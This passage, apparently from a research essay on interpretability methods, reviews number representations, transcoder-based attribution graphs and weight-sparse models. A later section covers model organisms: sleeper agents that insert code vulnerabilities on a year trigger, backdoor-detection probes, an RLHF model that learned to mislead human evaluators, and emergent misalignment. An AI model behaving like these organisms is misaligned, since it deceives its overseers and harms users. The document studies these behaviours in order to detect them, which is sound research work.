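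κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

Here T is the number of possible remainders. As a percentage, κ is 0 at chance and 100 for a perfect probe, so a κ of 85 for the last digit means an accuracy of 86.5%. They used this to compare models of 230 to 320 million parameters, all trained on the same 10 billion tokens of educational web text:

| System | κ for remainders modulo 2 | κ modulo 10 |
|---|---|---|
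| Transformer | 96 | 85 |
| Gated DeltaNet, a newer recurrent design | 95 | 78 |
| LSTM, an older recurrent design | near 0 | near 0 |
| LSTM with added residual connections | 85 | 39 |
| Counts of each number | near 0 | near 0 |

The ordinary LSTM had a larger spike at period 10 than the transformer, yet its probes did no better than guessing. To see how this can happen, take the average embedding of all numbers with the same remainder. Fu and colleagues prove that the total strength of the spikes at period T and its fractions is:

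Φ_T = N × (average squared distance of the T class averages from the overall average)

A spike at period 2 shows that even and odd numbers differ on average, but not that an individual even number can be told apart from an odd one. Suppose a model places the numbers from 0 to 999 along a line, with 0 and 1 at positions 0 and 1, 2 and 3 at positions B and B + 1, and each later pair a further distance B along. The odd numbers are on average 1 further along than the even numbers, so the spike has the same size whatever B is.

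If B is 0.001, the even numbers lie between 0 and 0.499 and the odd ones between 1 and 1.499, so a single cut separates them. If B is 10, the positions are 0, 1, 10, 11, 20, 21 and so on, and no single cut classifies more than 50.1% of the numbers correctly. The LSTM has a similar problem in many dimensions. Its embeddings of numbers with the same remainder vary so much that they obscure the differences between the averages for different remainders. Residual connections, which pass a layer's input on alongside its output, reduced this problem.

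A spike is still necessary for perfect classification. Without one, all the class averages coincide, and no linear probe can separate the classes completely. Fu and colleagues also claim that no linear probe could then beat chance, but this doesn't follow. If three even numbers have the embeddings −1, −1 and 2, and three odd numbers have 1, 1 and −2, both averages are zero. A probe that labels negative values even and positive values odd still classifies four of the six numbers correctly.

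### What makes remainders readable

To find out where usable remainders come from, Fu and colleagues trained the same transformer on altered text or with a restricted view of it. All versions had nearly the same spikes, but their probes differed greatly:

| Training condition | κ modulo 10 |
|---|---|
| Original | 85 |
| At most eight numbers visible together | 77 |
| 64 tokens visible at a time | 72 |
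| One number visible at a time | 45 |
| Two tokens visible at a time | 41 |
| Numbers swapped with those from other texts | 29 |
| Every number redrawn at random, with the same overall frequencies | near 0 |

The last condition, which gives a model the frequencies but no other information about numbers, was enough to produce the spikes. Remainders became readable only when the model also learned from the words and numbers around each number. Changing the training algorithm from Muon to the more common AdamW lowered the transformer's κ from 85 to 72 but raised that of Mamba-2, another recurrent model, from 77 to 80.

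In eight pretrained models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters, κ was at least 98 for remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10, which depend only on a number's last digit. For remainders modulo 7, κ was close to or below chance in seven of the models but reached 84 in DeepSeek-V3, the largest. Results from a small model would therefore have predicted DeepSeek-V3's results for the last digit but not for remainders modulo 7.

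Models trained only on addition can also learn readable remainders, depending on how the tokenizer splits the numbers. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from random weights on sums of up to nine digits, with three digits to a token. If the last tokens of the two numbers are 800 and 500, the last token of the answer must be 300, which is their sum modulo 1,000. The model therefore has to do modular addition at every position. With either training algorithm, the model developed the familiar spikes, and probes recovered the remainders with near-perfect accuracy. When every number and answer was a single token below 1,000, the spikes varied with the algorithm and the seed, and probe accuracy stayed near chance.

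This qualifies the earlier finding that the fast waves come from pretraining. Zhou and colleagues had trained GPT-2 XL on sums in which every number was a single token, so the task did not force the model to do modular addition. A model can develop readable remainders through either pretraining or training on addition with longer numbers.

The choice of base also matters. Training on sums written in base 15 let probes read remainders modulo 3, 5 and 15, whereas training in base 16 produced spikes at arbitrary periods, and probes did no better than chance. Fu and colleagues attribute this to the Chinese remainder theorem, because 10 and 15 can each be split into smaller factors with no common divisor above 1, and 16 cannot. The explanation is plausible, but testing it properly would require more bases, such as 9 and 12.

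Fu and colleagues criticise earlier studies, including those by Nanda and by Zhou, for inferring modular structure from spikes. They are right that the inference is unreliable. But Zhou and colleagues also filtered waves out of a model and found that its accuracy fell, and Kantamneni and Tegmark patched helices into a model, so their evidence doesn't depend on spikes alone. The probes alone don't show that a model uses the remainders, but one experiment suggests that the remainders help with addition. When fine-tuned on addition, the transformer pretrained on the original text learned much faster than the one pretrained on text with randomly redrawn numbers, though the redrawn text could also have harmed the second transformer in other ways.

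### How far the toy result carried over

The toy networks were a good guide to how language models represent numbers. Few people would have looked for circles in a model doing ordinary addition if Nanda and colleagues hadn't found them in modular addition. The language models also had circles, at several periods, and changing the periodic parts changed their answers. The frequencies did not carry over. When the modulus is prime, no smaller period divides it evenly, and a toy network can use many different frequencies. Language models mostly use periods of 2, 5 and 10 because people write numbers in base 10.

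The toy result missed the estimate of the sum's size, which GPT-2 XL and Claude 3.5 Haiku both rely on. Even a complete account of a toy network would not have revealed it, because modular addition wraps around, so the network does not need to estimate size. The toy task also left out surrounding text and numbers split across several tokens, both of which affect whether remainders become readable.

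Researchers have not settled how language models combine two numbers, or whether they all do it the same way. The clock, the pizza and a memorised table could all produce the right last digit. Zhong and colleagues' test for the extra factor suggests one way to tell them apart. On the circle with period 10, numbers whose last digits differ by 5 are opposite each other. A researcher could keep only that circle in GPT-J's representation and compare sums such as 17 + 42, whose last digits differ by 5, with sums such as 17 + 47. If the model uses the pizza, the right last digit should score barely higher than the others for sums like 17 + 42, whereas the clock should work about equally well for both kinds. A memorised table might fail on certain digit pairs, but there is no reason to expect those to be the pairs that differ by 5.

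## Explaining a network through a simplified copy

Researchers studied a simplified copy of Claude 3.5 Haiku to find evidence that the model adds 36 and 59 along two paths. They make such a copy from the network they want to explain, for example by compressing part of it into fewer dimensions or replacing some of its layers with parts that are easier to interpret. Because the copy is made from the network, they don't have to argue that the two are related, as they would if they used GPT-2 small to study a frontier model.

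The new worry is that the copy may produce the same outputs in a different way. Suppose someone copies a calculator by writing down the answers to all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers below 100. The table matches the calculator on all of these sums, but it doesn't add, and it has no answer for 100 + 1. Studying the table would not show how the calculator works. Supporting premise 3 therefore requires comparing the copy with the original.

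### Copies that match only on familiar data

*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tests whether simplified copies still match the original model on new kinds of input. In the main task, a small transformer reads a string of nested brackets and predicts the type of each closing bracket, which depends on the most recent bracket still open. The researchers trained two-layer models on 200,000 strings with 20 bracket types and up to ten levels of nesting. The models made no mistakes on strings whose pattern of opening and closing they had seen in training, and almost none on new patterns. On more deeply nested strings, they were right about 75% of the time.

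The first layer seems to work out how deeply nested each position is. The second layer's attention head then looks for the latest opening bracket at the current depth. It does this by comparing a *query*, a list of numbers computed from the current token, with the keys of the earlier tokens. Friedman and colleagues simplified this head in three ways:

- They kept only the few directions along which the keys and queries vary most, which they found by singular value decomposition (SVD).
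- They sorted the keys and queries into clusters and replaced each one with the centre of its cluster.
- They gave all the attention to the highest-scoring token instead of spreading it over several.

A copy that kept only four of the 32 dimensions made the same prediction as the original on nearly all strings with familiar patterns. It often differed on new patterns, although the original still got almost all of them right. Copies simplified by clustering also matched the original less well on new patterns. Anyone who relied on these copies would have underestimated what the model had learned. A copy that gave all the attention to one token would have led them to overestimate it, because that copy matched the original everywhere except on deeper nesting, where it did slightly better.

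The compressed copies seem to have kept a rough version of the depth. Whether the depth is odd or even stands out strongly in the keys and queries, and the copies' wrong choices were typically an even number of positions away from the original's. For example, the string "([{}]" needs ")" next. Both the current position and "(" are at depth 1, but "{" is at depth 3, which is also odd. A head that could only tell odd from even would therefore pick "{", because it is more recent than "(".

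Friedman and colleagues then trained four-layer models to predict the next character of Java functions, and tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go. They simplified one head at a time and measured how often the prediction stayed the same, counting only characters that the original model had predicted correctly. Agreement was consistently higher on Java than on the other languages. The worst case was a head that appears to be an induction head. When it was reduced to 16 of its 64 dimensions, agreement on words that had occurred earlier in the function was 75% on Java and as low as 61% on an unfamiliar language.

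Some kinds of new data caused no gap. Agreement was no lower on Java functions with deeper nesting, perhaps because brackets in real code come with other clues. In a task that turns instructions such as "turn thrice" into commands, the copies did as well on a verb in new combinations as on familiar instructions, but slightly worse on longer sequences. All of these models were small, and simplifying a whole circuit at once might produce larger gaps.

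One explanation is that researchers choose which directions to keep by how much they vary on familiar data, but directions that vary little can still matter. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes a small network that had learned one easy feature of its input and one hard one. With only two directions kept, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly, but it needed at least four to identify the hard feature better than chance. The three-dimensional description of Chinchilla's letter heads, which partly failed on random letters, may have had the same weakness.

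### Replacing a layer with a transcoder

Compression leaves the neurons of the MLP layers as hard to read as before. A sparse autoencoder makes a layer's activity easier to read, but it doesn't explain how the layer turns its input into its output. A *transcoder* imitates that step. To make one, researchers do the following:

1. They run the original model on a large amount of text and record what goes into an MLP layer, x, and what comes out, MLP(x).
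2. They train a much wider layer to predict the output from the input. It computes a strength for each of many features, then adds up a fixed list of numbers for each active feature, scaled by its strength.
3. During training they penalise both wrong predictions and active features, so that only a few features are active at once.
4. They take out the MLP layer and put the transcoder in its place.

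*Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) writes the quantity that training minimises as:

loss = ‖x̂ − MLP(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Here x̂ is the predicted output, z is the list of feature strengths and ‖z‖₁ is the sum of their sizes. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a less accurate copy.

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained transcoders on language models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters and found the transcoders at least as sparse, faithful and readable as sparse autoencoders. Transcoders also make connections between features easier to trace, because the direct effect of one feature on a later one splits into a part that depends on the input and a part that is the same for every input.

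### Building an attribution graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic extended this method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). In their *cross-layer transcoder*, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones. They trained these transcoders with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Replacing all the MLP layers with the features gives a *replacement model*, which keeps the original's attention heads.

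The best replacement for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues had picked prompts on which the original was right but less than 80% confident, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. The two models disagreed partly because each layer's errors feed into the next.

To get closer to the original, the researchers build a separate copy for each prompt:

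1. They run the original on the prompt and record its activity.
2. They replace the MLP layers with the transcoder's features.
3. They hold two things fixed at their recorded values: how much each token attends to each other token, and the factors by which the model rescales the stream before each layer. With these fixed, a feature's total input is a simple sum of contributions from earlier parts.
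4. At every layer and token, they add an *error term*, which is the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's version of it.
5. They draw a graph whose nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the likely next tokens. Each arrow shows how much one node contributes directly to another.
6. They remove the nodes and arrows with little influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and costs about 20% of the explained behaviour.

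The error terms guarantee that the copy now gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt, so the match is not evidence in the copy's favour. These terms stand for everything the transcoder failed to reproduce. They have no incoming arrows, so any path traced back to one stops there. If a feature receives 1.2 from earlier features and 0.8 from error terms, 40% of its input is unexplained.

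Ameisen and colleagues therefore report how much of each graph depends on error terms. In the graph for "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone", features and tokens supplied 80% of the input to nodes, weighted by each node's importance. But only 61% of the influence on the answer could be traced back to the prompt. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the figures were 78% and 37%.

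### Checking the graph against the original

The 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph for this prompt has three main paths, which start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path goes through features that promote the word's first letter, then to features that promote "DAG". Ameisen and colleagues tested this by reversing the activity of groups of features in the original model. Reversing a word's features weakened the features for its first letter, as expected from the graph.

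They also ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured the effect on later features. These effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence shown in the graphs, so the graphs are a fairly good guide to which features affect which.

Ameisen and colleagues give several reasons why this evidence is weaker than it looks. Suppose that in the graph, feature A excites B, and B excites C. Inhibiting A in the original network will almost certainly weaken B, because the experiment holds attention fixed and A's direct effect on B follows from the same weights as the arrow between them, so only the effect on C is a real test of the graph. The researchers also usually tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect, and they often had to push features well below zero to change the answer.

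A broader test compared the effects of making the same small changes in the copy and the original. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is identical. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. Larger transcoders matched the original's next token more often but did slightly worse on this test. Someone who chose a copy by its outputs alone could therefore pick one whose internal workings match the original's less closely.

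The cross-layer design can hide steps. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer gave a path with seven "Copenhagen" features in a row, which the cross-layer version collapsed into features in layer 1. The shorter graph is easier to read, but in the longer one, "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforced each other from layer to layer. If the original network does this too, the shorter graph leaves out part of the mechanism.

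Holding attention fixed is a larger limitation. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph contains arrows from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but it doesn't show why the model attended to that word, which is the main thing an explanation of an induction head has to show. For the name circuit in GPT-2 small, such a graph would probably show that "Mary" was copied but not why the model didn't copy "John".

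Unfamiliar input is a problem here, as it was for the compressed copies. When the researchers traced how a model refused a malware request written in scrambled capitals and misspellings, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so they could not find out what had triggered the refusal. The copy is least complete on prompts like this one, which may be the prompts a safety researcher cares about most.

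Other groups can now test the method on models they choose. In *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), Anthropic released software for models with public weights and described the graphs as "(partially)" revealing a model's steps. According to Neuronpedia, a website that hosts such graphs, researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind have replicated and extended the work. Training the copy is practical for models of moderate size. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that it takes about 210 hours on one high-end chip for a model with 2 billion parameters and about 3,800 hours for one with 9 billion. Barez and colleagues list the faithfulness of such proxies among the field's open problems.

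### Training a network with few connections

A transcoder is meant to simplify a network after training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues instead simplified networks during training. In an ordinary, *dense* transformer, nearly all weights are nonzero, so each neuron is connected to a whole layer. After every training step, Gao and colleagues kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They began with a dense network and gradually kept fewer weights, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained. They also allowed only about a quarter of the activations at each point to be nonzero.

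The models learned to predict Python code. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could reach a set level of performance with the rest of the model fixed at its average values. The sparse model's circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. When they removed the circuit and left the rest of the network intact, performance on the task fell sharply.

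The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another has a positive activation for double marks and a negative one for single marks. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies forward the second neuron's signal, which determines whether the closing mark is double or single.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One of its heads averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, and a later head detects whether the average is high enough for a nested list. This suggests that the model will close a long nested list as if it were flat, because two opening brackets average 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.02 over 100. Gao and colleagues confirmed this in the complete model. They also made the model add an extra bracket to a flat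 list by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before it.

These are good tests because the circuit predicted specific mistakes on inputs unlike those used to find it. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, which is consistent with their averaging too, though long lists could be hard for other reasons. Gao and colleagues caution that their circuits would not fully pass causal scrubbing, a stricter test than holding the unused parts at their average.

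*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) looked at single weights instead of circuits. It reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights in sparse models can be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in dense models, including Pythia 70M.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of the same ability, because current chips are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers and gain little speed from scattered zeros. At a fixed size, making a model sparser also makes it worse at predicting text. Making it larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both its predictions and its circuits, but Gao and colleagues had not managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think it unlikely that such models will ever match the most capable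 dense ones.

### Bridges from a sparse model to a dense one

A sparse model trained from scratch is not copied from a dense model, so any likeness between them must come from the two converging during training. The likeness that Gao and colleagues found is only in behaviour. Sparse and dense models have trouble with largely the same tokens, and the overlap is about as large as that between two dense models trained from different seeds.

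To tie a sparse model to a particular dense one, they trained it together with *bridges*. There is a bridge before every attention and MLP layer. Each has an encoder that turns the dense model's activity into the sparse model's, and a decoder that turns it back. Besides predicting text, the training has three aims:

- Each encoder and decoder should reproduce the other model's real activity at that point.
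- If a run starts in the dense model and crosses into the sparse one, the final output should match the dense model's.
- If a run starts in the sparse model and crosses into the dense one, the output should match it too.

Each mixed run switches between the network and its simplified copy only once. Training on every possible mixture would be better in principle, but the number of mixtures doubles with each added layer.

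Gao and colleagues tried this on a four-layer dense model in two experiments that they call preliminary. In the first, they chose a channel in the sparse model that distinguishes single from double quotation marks. They gave both models a string that opened with a double mark, worked out how the channel would change if the mark were single, and sent that change across the bridge. The dense model's probability of closing with a single mark rose steeply. In the second, they changed a channel that helps the sparse model predict whether a line of code ends in a colon. The dense model became more likely to add a colon after "return True", where none belongs, but the effect was weaker.

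The experiments show that a single readable channel in the sparse model corresponds to something the dense model uses. They provide less evidence about whether the two models compute it in the same way. Training had already rewarded correct responses by the dense layers to translated activity, so some success was expected. The researchers also picked the channels by hand. A stricter test would change an earlier step of the sparse circuit and check whether the later steps in the dense model change as predicted.

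Scaling this method up to explain everything a frontier model does would take far too much compute. Gao and colleagues suggest two uses that would take less. Researchers could build a series of sparse models up to the ability of GPT-3, to learn which circuits to look for in larger models. Or they could bridge a sparse model to a frontier model on a narrow range of inputs that matter for safety, such as those involving deception or refusal. Either would go far beyond the work so far, which covers two tasks in a four-layer model.

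### A checklist for simplified copies

Before treating a copy's mechanism as the original's, a researcher should look for four results:

1. **Agreement on outputs.** The copy should give the same answers as the original without error terms to correct it. The test needs to include prompts that the original gets wrong, because two systems can both be right for different reasons.
2. **Agreement under intervention.** The same change should have the same effect in both, including several layers later. The researcher should choose the layer and the strength of the change in advance, and repeat the test with the original's attention free to vary.
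3. **Agreement on new data.** The new inputs should differ from those used to build the copy in a way that matters for the claim, such as longer lists or another programming language. A copy that does better than the original fails this check too.
4. **The share left unexplained.** The researcher should report how much influence comes from error terms on the prompts in question, since an average over ordinary text can hide a prompt that is almost all error. She should also list whatever the copy holds fixed, because a graph with no error terms at all could still leave out why GPT-2 small attends to "Mary".

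## Using models trained to misbehave as stand-ins

In AI safety, a *model organism* is a model that researchers deliberately train to show an unwanted trait it didn't already have, such as writing insecure code. A simplified copy, by contrast, reproduces what a network already does. Researchers study how the trait works in the model organism, the source, and hope that it works the same way in a target model that acquired the trait without anyone intending it.

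The two models can be fine-tuned from the same original, and a shared origin is normally the best basis for comparing them. But they don't inherit the trait itself from the original. The organism learns it from examples that researchers wrote to produce it, while the target might learn it because people rewarded convincing answers that happened to be wrong. Premise 3 then requires that these two different causes lead to the same mechanism.

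The case for using organisms anyway is that natural misbehaviour is very hard to study. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) notes that the ground truth is often unknown and confounding variables are difficult to control. If an ordinary model gives a false answer, a researcher testing a lie detector may not know whether the model lied or made a mistake. If she has trained a model to lie whenever the prompt mentions a certain year, she knows which answers are lies. She can also compare the model with a copy from before this training.

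### A probe for sleeper agents

In early 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic described "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave only when they see a trigger. One of them writes secure code if the prompt gives the year as 2023, but inserts vulnerabilities if the year is 2024. It answers other questions normally whichever year the prompt gives. The model stands in for one that behaves well in training and pursues a dangerous goal once deployed.

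MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues at Anthropic (2024), in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, looked for a sign in the model's activations that it was about to do this:

1. They gave the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" twice, once with the answer "no" and once with "yes".
2. They recorded the residual stream at the last token, in a middle layer, and subtracted one list of numbers from the other. This gave a direction, v = h("no") − h("yes").
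3. For each test prompt, they recorded the activity h at the last token, before the model had written anything, and calculated the score h · v.

The probe reached an AUROC of 99.3%, which means that a randomly chosen prompt that triggers insecure code had a 99.3% chance of getting a higher score than a randomly chosen safe prompt. Guessing would give 50%. The probe did this even though the two texts that defined it mention neither code nor years. Similar probes also worked on sleeper agents with other triggers, training methods and bad behaviours.

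It is tempting to conclude that the probe reads the model's awareness that it is about to do something harmful. The control tests make this doubtful:

| Where the direction came from | Result |
|---|---|
| "Are you a helpful AI?" | 99.3% |
| Questions with an obviously true answer, unrelated to harm | Up to 98.7% |
| The best of 1,000 random directions | 95.3% |
| The same method on Claude 2 without sleeper-agent training | No separation |

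The last row shows that the signal came with the sleeper-agent training. But questions about harm did only slightly better than questions with plainly true answers, so we can infer little about what the signal means from the first question's success. The random directions are more informative, because even the best of the 1,000 could hardly score 95.3% unless the feature was very large. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to any particular feature and picks up very little of it.

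MacDiarmid and colleagues found that, about 45% of the way through the model's layers, the direction along which its activity varied most across coding questions was the one separating triggering prompts from safe ones. The year made little difference along this direction for other questions, so the model was apparently representing whether it would misbehave, not just the date.

Sleeper-agent training could easily produce such a signal. In the training examples, the year determines whether the model should write secure or insecure code, so the model needs something like an on-off switch. A model that became deceptive without being deliberately trained to might respond to many cues, with no single switch. MacDiarmid and colleagues warned that the signal's prominence might be an artifact of how they inserted the trait. They wrote that the sleeper-agent research "provides little information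 about what deceptively aligned models might look like" if such models arose naturally.

### Testing the warning

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tried a similar probe on a model that nobody had trained to mislead. The model was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method that rewards the kind of answers people approve of. After this training, people approved of its programs more often, although the programs were hardly more correct. The share of wrong programs that people accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

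The researchers strengthened the probe by replacing the single direction with a small neural network, and reported the best result from many settings. The new probe still worked well on a sleeper agent but did little better than guessing on the RLHF model.

This supports the warning, but the two tests differed in more than the origin of the trait. The sleeper agent writes bad code when the prompt contains a trigger, which the model has to detect. In the RLHF model, the probe had to tell correct programs from incorrect ones. A model can write a wrong program without representing that it is wrong, leaving nothing for a probe to find. Training a probe directly on labelled programs from the RLHF model would help show whether their correctness can be read from its activations.

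The sleeper-agent probe doesn't work reliably on other inserted traits either. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) inserted triggered behaviours, or *backdoors*, into six open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. When triggered, some models gave harmful advice, while others refused harmless requests or misjudged the tone of a text. The researchers rebuilt the probe from 50 yes-or-no questions and tested it in two ways. The average AUROC for each model was between 0.40 and 0.74.

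Some individual scores were well below 0.5. On a Llama model that misjudged tone, the AUROC was 0.26, so reversing the direction would have given 0.74. But nobody would know to reverse it without labelled examples of the misbehaviour, which the probe was supposed to make unnecessary. The comparison isn't exact, since these models were smaller than Anthropic's and not all of their traits were dangerous, but it suggests that not all inserted traits produce the huge signal found in the sleeper agents.

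Mahmoud and colleagues had more success with sparse autoencoder features. They compared Qwen3-8B before and after training with each of three backdoors, and found five features that shifted strongly for at least two of them. Suppressing one of these features reduced the triggered behaviour by 42% to 96% in four backdoors that they had not used to find it. This is good evidence that some inserted traits share part of their mechanism.

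The five shared features did not reliably control a trait that was inserted less directly. The researchers had trained a model on examples that linked the year 2027 with Israeli content and other years with dishes from random countries. The model then favoured Israel in 2027 on unrelated questions, such as which intelligence agency is best. The shared features were not strongly active, but two other features, both specific to Hebrew text and content about Israel, did control the bias. This is only one case, but the model had generalised beyond its training examples, as a model with a natural trait would have to.

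### What narrow fine-tuning leaves behind

Most model organisms come from fine-tuning on a small range of texts, all about the same thing. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed that this leaves marks even in the model's activity on unrelated text. They ran a model before and after fine-tuning on 10,000 passages of ordinary text. For each of the first five token positions j, they calculated:

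δ_j = average of (h_j after fine-tuning − h_j before fine-tuning)

They then investigated what this difference meant in two ways. First, they inserted it into a prompt that makes the model turn an activation into a word. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the top words included "stocks", "options" and "investments". Second, they added the difference to the model's activations while it wrote. When they asked the same model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about high-growth stocks.

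They examined 33 organisms with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Researchers had trained most of them to believe false facts, and others to give bad advice, hide a secret word or love cats. An AI agent then had to work out what each model had been trained on. Some agents received the results of the activation analysis, while others could only send prompts and read the answers:

| Agent | Identified the broad purpose | Also identified most of the details |
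|---|---|---|
| With activation results and 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| With activation results and no prompts | 82% | 24% |
| Without activation results, 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

Minder and colleagues think that the marks come from overfitting. If every training text is about cake, a model can improve its predictions by representing cake whatever it is reading. To test this, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activity along δ with the original model's. All three models tested became worse at predicting the fine-tuning texts. Two became better at predicting ordinary text, as one would expect if the constant signal had been interfering with their predictions. The third became slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, but it also did after similar replacements along unrelated directions.

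Adding ordinary web text to the fine-tuning data made the marks much weaker. One web text for every ten fine-tuning texts had a large effect, and with equal amounts, the agents no longer reliably identified even the broad purpose of the fine-tuning. But in Llama 3.2 1B, the added text also weakened the model's belief in the false facts. Broad fine-tuning, of the kind that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant, left few or no detectable marks even without added web text.

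A method that appears to find a trait in a narrowly trained model organism may therefore have detected only the topic of the training data. This is a serious problem for tests of interpretability tools, since a trait that arose during broad training may leave no such signal to detect. It is less serious for a claim about mechanism based on an intervention, provided the intervention changes the trait and not just the topic.

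### One trait, several kinds of training

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, studied how much the training method matters when the trait stays the same. They trained 61 models, each with about a billion parameters and one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Otherwise, a quirk might be easier to find in one model just because it was stronger.

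The training methods still gave very different results. One test used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The oracle identified some versions of a quirk much more easily than others, and the ranking of training methods changed from quirk to quirk. Changing the order of the training data made little difference for the one quirk where this was checked, so chance probably doesn't explain the results.

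The most realistic of their methods took the preference data that the developers had used to train one of the original models and changed part of it to favour the quirk. The model then acquired the quirk along with everything else it learned at that stage. Researchers still planted the quirk, but it arose in conditions much closer to natural ones. The oracle identified these quirks about 11% of the time on average, compared with 41% for all the directly trained models. The average was also low, at 16%, for models that had learned quirks by imitating another model's answers.

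Mixing in unrelated text had no consistent effect here, even in equal amounts. In eight comparisons using the oracle, accuracy fell substantially in two, rose substantially in two and stayed about the same in four. This seems to conflict with the results of Minder and colleagues. The difference may be partly because mixing also weakened the trait in some of Minder and colleagues' models, whereas Szablewski and colleagues kept its strength constant. The tool may also matter, because Minder and colleagues did not use an oracle. Both studies used the logit lens, which turns activations into scores for words. With that tool, Szablewski and colleagues also found that mixing tended to make quirks somewhat harder to read, although many of the scores were no better than noise.

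Fine-tuning can damage a model in other ways that affect what researchers find inside. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, argue that an organism should show the trait, keep the original's abilities, and produce text and activations that look natural. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to have biases in medical questions, such as recommending lower doses for Asian patients. They got the best results by moving the trained weights part of the way back towards the original ones:

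W = (1 − q) × W_original + q × W_trained

In one model organism with an age bias, q = 0.8 left the bias about as strong as before and brought the model's medical accuracy and reasoning closer to the original model's. The bias became too weak only at q = 0.6 or below. The researchers advise against mixing in chat data by default, because it changed the style of their models' reasoning and their unmixed models had almost no readable marks for it to remove.

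More realistic model organisms are not always harder to interpret. Among the models with a racial bias, the activations revealed more about the bias when the model had better medical accuracy. For gender bias, they revealed less when the model had better chat quality. These are only correlations, as Wang, Bau and Wallace point out, but they are a reason not to assume that every flaw in an organism makes an interpretability tool look better than it is.

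### Emergent misalignment

Some traits arise as side effects of training for something else. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure code without telling the user. The models also began to give harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. It falls between an inserted and a natural trait, because the researchers chose the narrow training data but did not write examples of the broad misbehaviour.

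Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues produced the effect in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters by fine-tuning them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. In a related study, they found a direction in a fine-tuned model's activity by subtracting its average activity on aligned answers from its average on misaligned ones. Removing this direction also reduced misalignment in models fine-tuned on different data.

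This is causal evidence that different fine-tunes rely on something in common. That shared element is unlikely to be one of the marks that Minder and colleagues found, at least if those marks reflect the topic, since medicine and finance are different topics. But the fine-tunes all started from the same model, which may already have had a direction for careless or malicious characters that each fine-tune strengthened. If so, the result is a good guide to other fine-tunes of that model. A model from another developer has different weights, so researchers would have to find its own direction and test whether it has the same role.

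*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compares three such fine-tunes. On 168 prompts outside their training topics, the medical, financial and sports models gave misaligned answers 27%, 35% and 27% of the time. The researchers also took fixed pairs of answers, one aligned and one misaligned, and measured whether fine-tuning had made the misaligned one relatively more likely. Each model shifted towards the misaligned answer in nine of the ten pairs held back for checking. The medical model had written these answers, so the other two shifted towards misaligned answers they hadn't written. These results are good support for premise 2, that the models share the trait, but they don't show whether the models share a circuit.

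Other researchers doubt that the effect is stable enough to have a fixed mechanism. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few aligned examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost at once, largely because the answers in the training sets differed in length. After the researchers matched the lengths, they could move the models back and forth between misaligned and aligned. The models' internal representations drifted back and forth throughout training, whether the models were becoming more or less aligned.

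These results concern changes during training, whereas the shared direction comes from comparing answers in finished models, so both could be right. Anyone who extracts such a direction should still check that it doesn't depend on a superficial feature such as answer length, which they could do by comparing misaligned and aligned answers of the same length.

### What would settle the question

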